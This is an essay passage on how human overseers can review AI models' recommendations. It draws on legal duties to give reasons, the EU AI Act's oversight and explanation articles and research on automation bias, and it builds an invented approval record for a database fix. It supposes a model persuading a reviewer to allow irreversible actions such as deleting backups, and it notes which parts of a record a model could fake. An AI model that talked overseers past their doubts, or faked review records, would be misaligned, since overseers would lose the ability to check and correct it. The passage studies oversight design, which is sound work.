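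A model will often have an answer to an overseer's doubt. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar problem in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he read unorthodox theories of ancient history, each one convinced him until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him until he read the reply. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field and should stay with the mainstream view, even if he could not refute the case against it.

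His reason is that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced provides no evidence. The principle is easy to apply to an unusual request. Suppose a model asks for permission to delete a company's old backups, and only 5% of such requests are justified. The reviewer finds 95% of the justified requests convincing, and also 60% of the others. Her conviction then changes the odds from 1 to 19 to:

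(0.95 / 0.60) × (1 / 19) ≈ 1 to 12

The chance that the request is justified rises only from 5% to about 8%. If she found true and false arguments equally convincing, the chance would stay at 5%. She can therefore tell the model that she has no answer to its argument and still refuse the request.

As a general policy, this would make it impossible to learn anything surprising from a model. Alexander does not recommend it to everyone, and he is glad that some experts take strange arguments seriously and test them. His advice suits an overseer who doesn't know the subject well, faces an action that she cannot undo, and has no way to check the claim. If she can test the claim, she doesn't need to ask how convincing the argument was. Staying with the usual view also helps only if that view is reasonably good. It doesn't help engineers who have always blamed the network when the fault is in the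 database.

### Duties to give reasons in law

Courts have long dealt with officials who act on a feeling. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court considered the actions of a Cleveland detective who could not say exactly why he had first noticed two men on a street corner, except that they "didn't look right". He watched them walk past the same shop window about a dozen times, looking in and then conferring, and suspected they were planning a robbery. He searched them for weapons and found two guns.

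The Court upheld the search, but ruled that an officer must be able to justify a search with "specific and articulable facts", not just a hunch. The detective's hunch justified watching the men, which intruded on nobody, and what he then saw justified the search. An organisation could treat an overseer's unexplained doubt in much the same way, as a reason to look more closely but not, by itself, to act.

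Such a duty can become routine, as it later did in New York. Police officers there recorded their grounds for each stop by ticking boxes on a form, including one for "furtive movements". In 2013, a federal judge reviewed 4.4 million stops made between 2004 and 2012. Officers had searched people for weapons in about half of them and found one in 1.5% of those searches. The judge ruled that the city had violated people's constitutional rights. The forms did not prevent the unjustified stops, although nobody could have counted them without those records.

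US administrative law requires government agencies to explain their decisions. Since the *Chenery* decisions of the 1940s, courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had doubts about the seat belts but had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. A record that lists the options considered lets reviewers see such an omission.

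Courts can even reject a reason because it was not the real one. In 2019, the Supreme Court considered a plan to add a citizenship question to the US census. The Commerce Secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had later looked for a department to request it, so the Court rejected his reason as contrived. It could detect this only because it had emails and other records from before the decision. An auditor who has only an overseer's final justification could not.

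Judges have a similar duty. In New Jersey, a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must state the facts they found and their conclusions of law. Lumbroso describes a 1980 case in which the state's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge had awarded money without saying how he estimated the amount.

European law deals with AI systems directly. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union, she was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand how the company had used her data. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different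 data would have changed the result, which is very close to a reversal condition.

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

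Article 14 does not require overseers to record why they accepted an output, and it does not generally require them to check it. Article 86 does require an explanation, but to the people affected. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. An organisation could meet this duty by explaining a decision well, even if nobody there had properly examined it.

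These rules are also not fully in force. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only listed high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027, so its practical effect before then is doubtful.

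Ben Green (2022) argues that human oversight policies often fail because people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. The research suggested that people followed bad advice, overrode good advice, and did not reliably correct unfair results. In Green's view, the policies then do harm, because having a person sign off makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to that person. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that their form of oversight works.

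Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, raise a related problem with Article 14. The Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias also depends on a system's design and where people use it. Courts would also find it hard to decide whether someone had been sufficiently aware of the bias. A duty to name a check is easier to enforce because an inspector can ask to see the result. That duty would meet Green's demand only if the organisation also measured how many wrong outputs its overseers let through.

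### A review record for one approval

The invented record below shows what the strictest version of the rule might produce for the payment failure. The model has recommended raising the database's limit on simultaneous connections from 200 to 400.

| Question | The engineer's entry |
|---|---|
| What did you think before you read the analysis? (saved at 09:05) | Probably the network, 60%. Database 25%, something else 15% |
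| What are you approving? | Raising the connection limit from 200 to 400 |
| What else did you consider? | Replacing a network switch, undoing Tuesday's software update, waiting a day |
| What is your main reason? | The database refused connections from 02:14. The first network alarm came at 02:18 |
| Where did that reason come from? | Page 12 of the model's analysis. I confirmed both times in the original logs |
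| What did you test yourself? | I replayed that night's traffic on a spare machine, three times with each limit. It failed every time at 200 and never at 400 |
| How sure are you, and why not more? | 90%. The spare machine has a simpler network than the live service |
| What finding would reverse the decision? | A failure at 400 in the same test, or a difference of four minutes or more between the two logs' clocks |
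| What did you not check? | Pages 13 to 40, and whether the two clocks agree |

Her colleague can now compare the two clocks in a few minutes, where before he could only reread the forty pages. He knows from the record that the result matters. He can also see that she changed her mind after reading the analysis and ask her why. If the service fails again with the limit at 400, the company will know to reopen this approval.

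The record also contains a mistake that the engineer did not notice. She replayed the traffic from the night of the failure. If a network fault had interrupted customers' payments, their phones would have kept retrying, and the recorded traffic would include those retries. They could use up 200 connections even if the database had been working properly. The test would then fail at 200 and pass at 400 whether the database or the network was the original cause. A network fault too brief to set off an alarm could have started the failure before 02:14.

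Someone who only checks that every box on the form has an entry would miss this. A colleague who knows how payment apps behave could notice it, because she recorded which traffic she used. He could then ask her to repeat the test with traffic from an ordinary night. If she had written only "reproduced the failure on a spare machine", he would probably have accepted it.

The record would not help with a cause neither of them thought of, or with a false belief they share. It also cannot show whether the times in the logs convinced her, but that does not affect how good the test is. She could even have asked the model to fill in the form, and then only the saved first opinion and the computer's own log of the test would be hard to fake.

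Filling in the full record properly might take two hours, most of it spent on the test. That is reasonable for a change to a payment system, but not for each of the hundreds of small commands that a coding agent asks permission to run. A company that demanded the full record every time would soon get the same few sentences on every form, as the New York police did, so it should require the record only for decisions that are hard to reverse.
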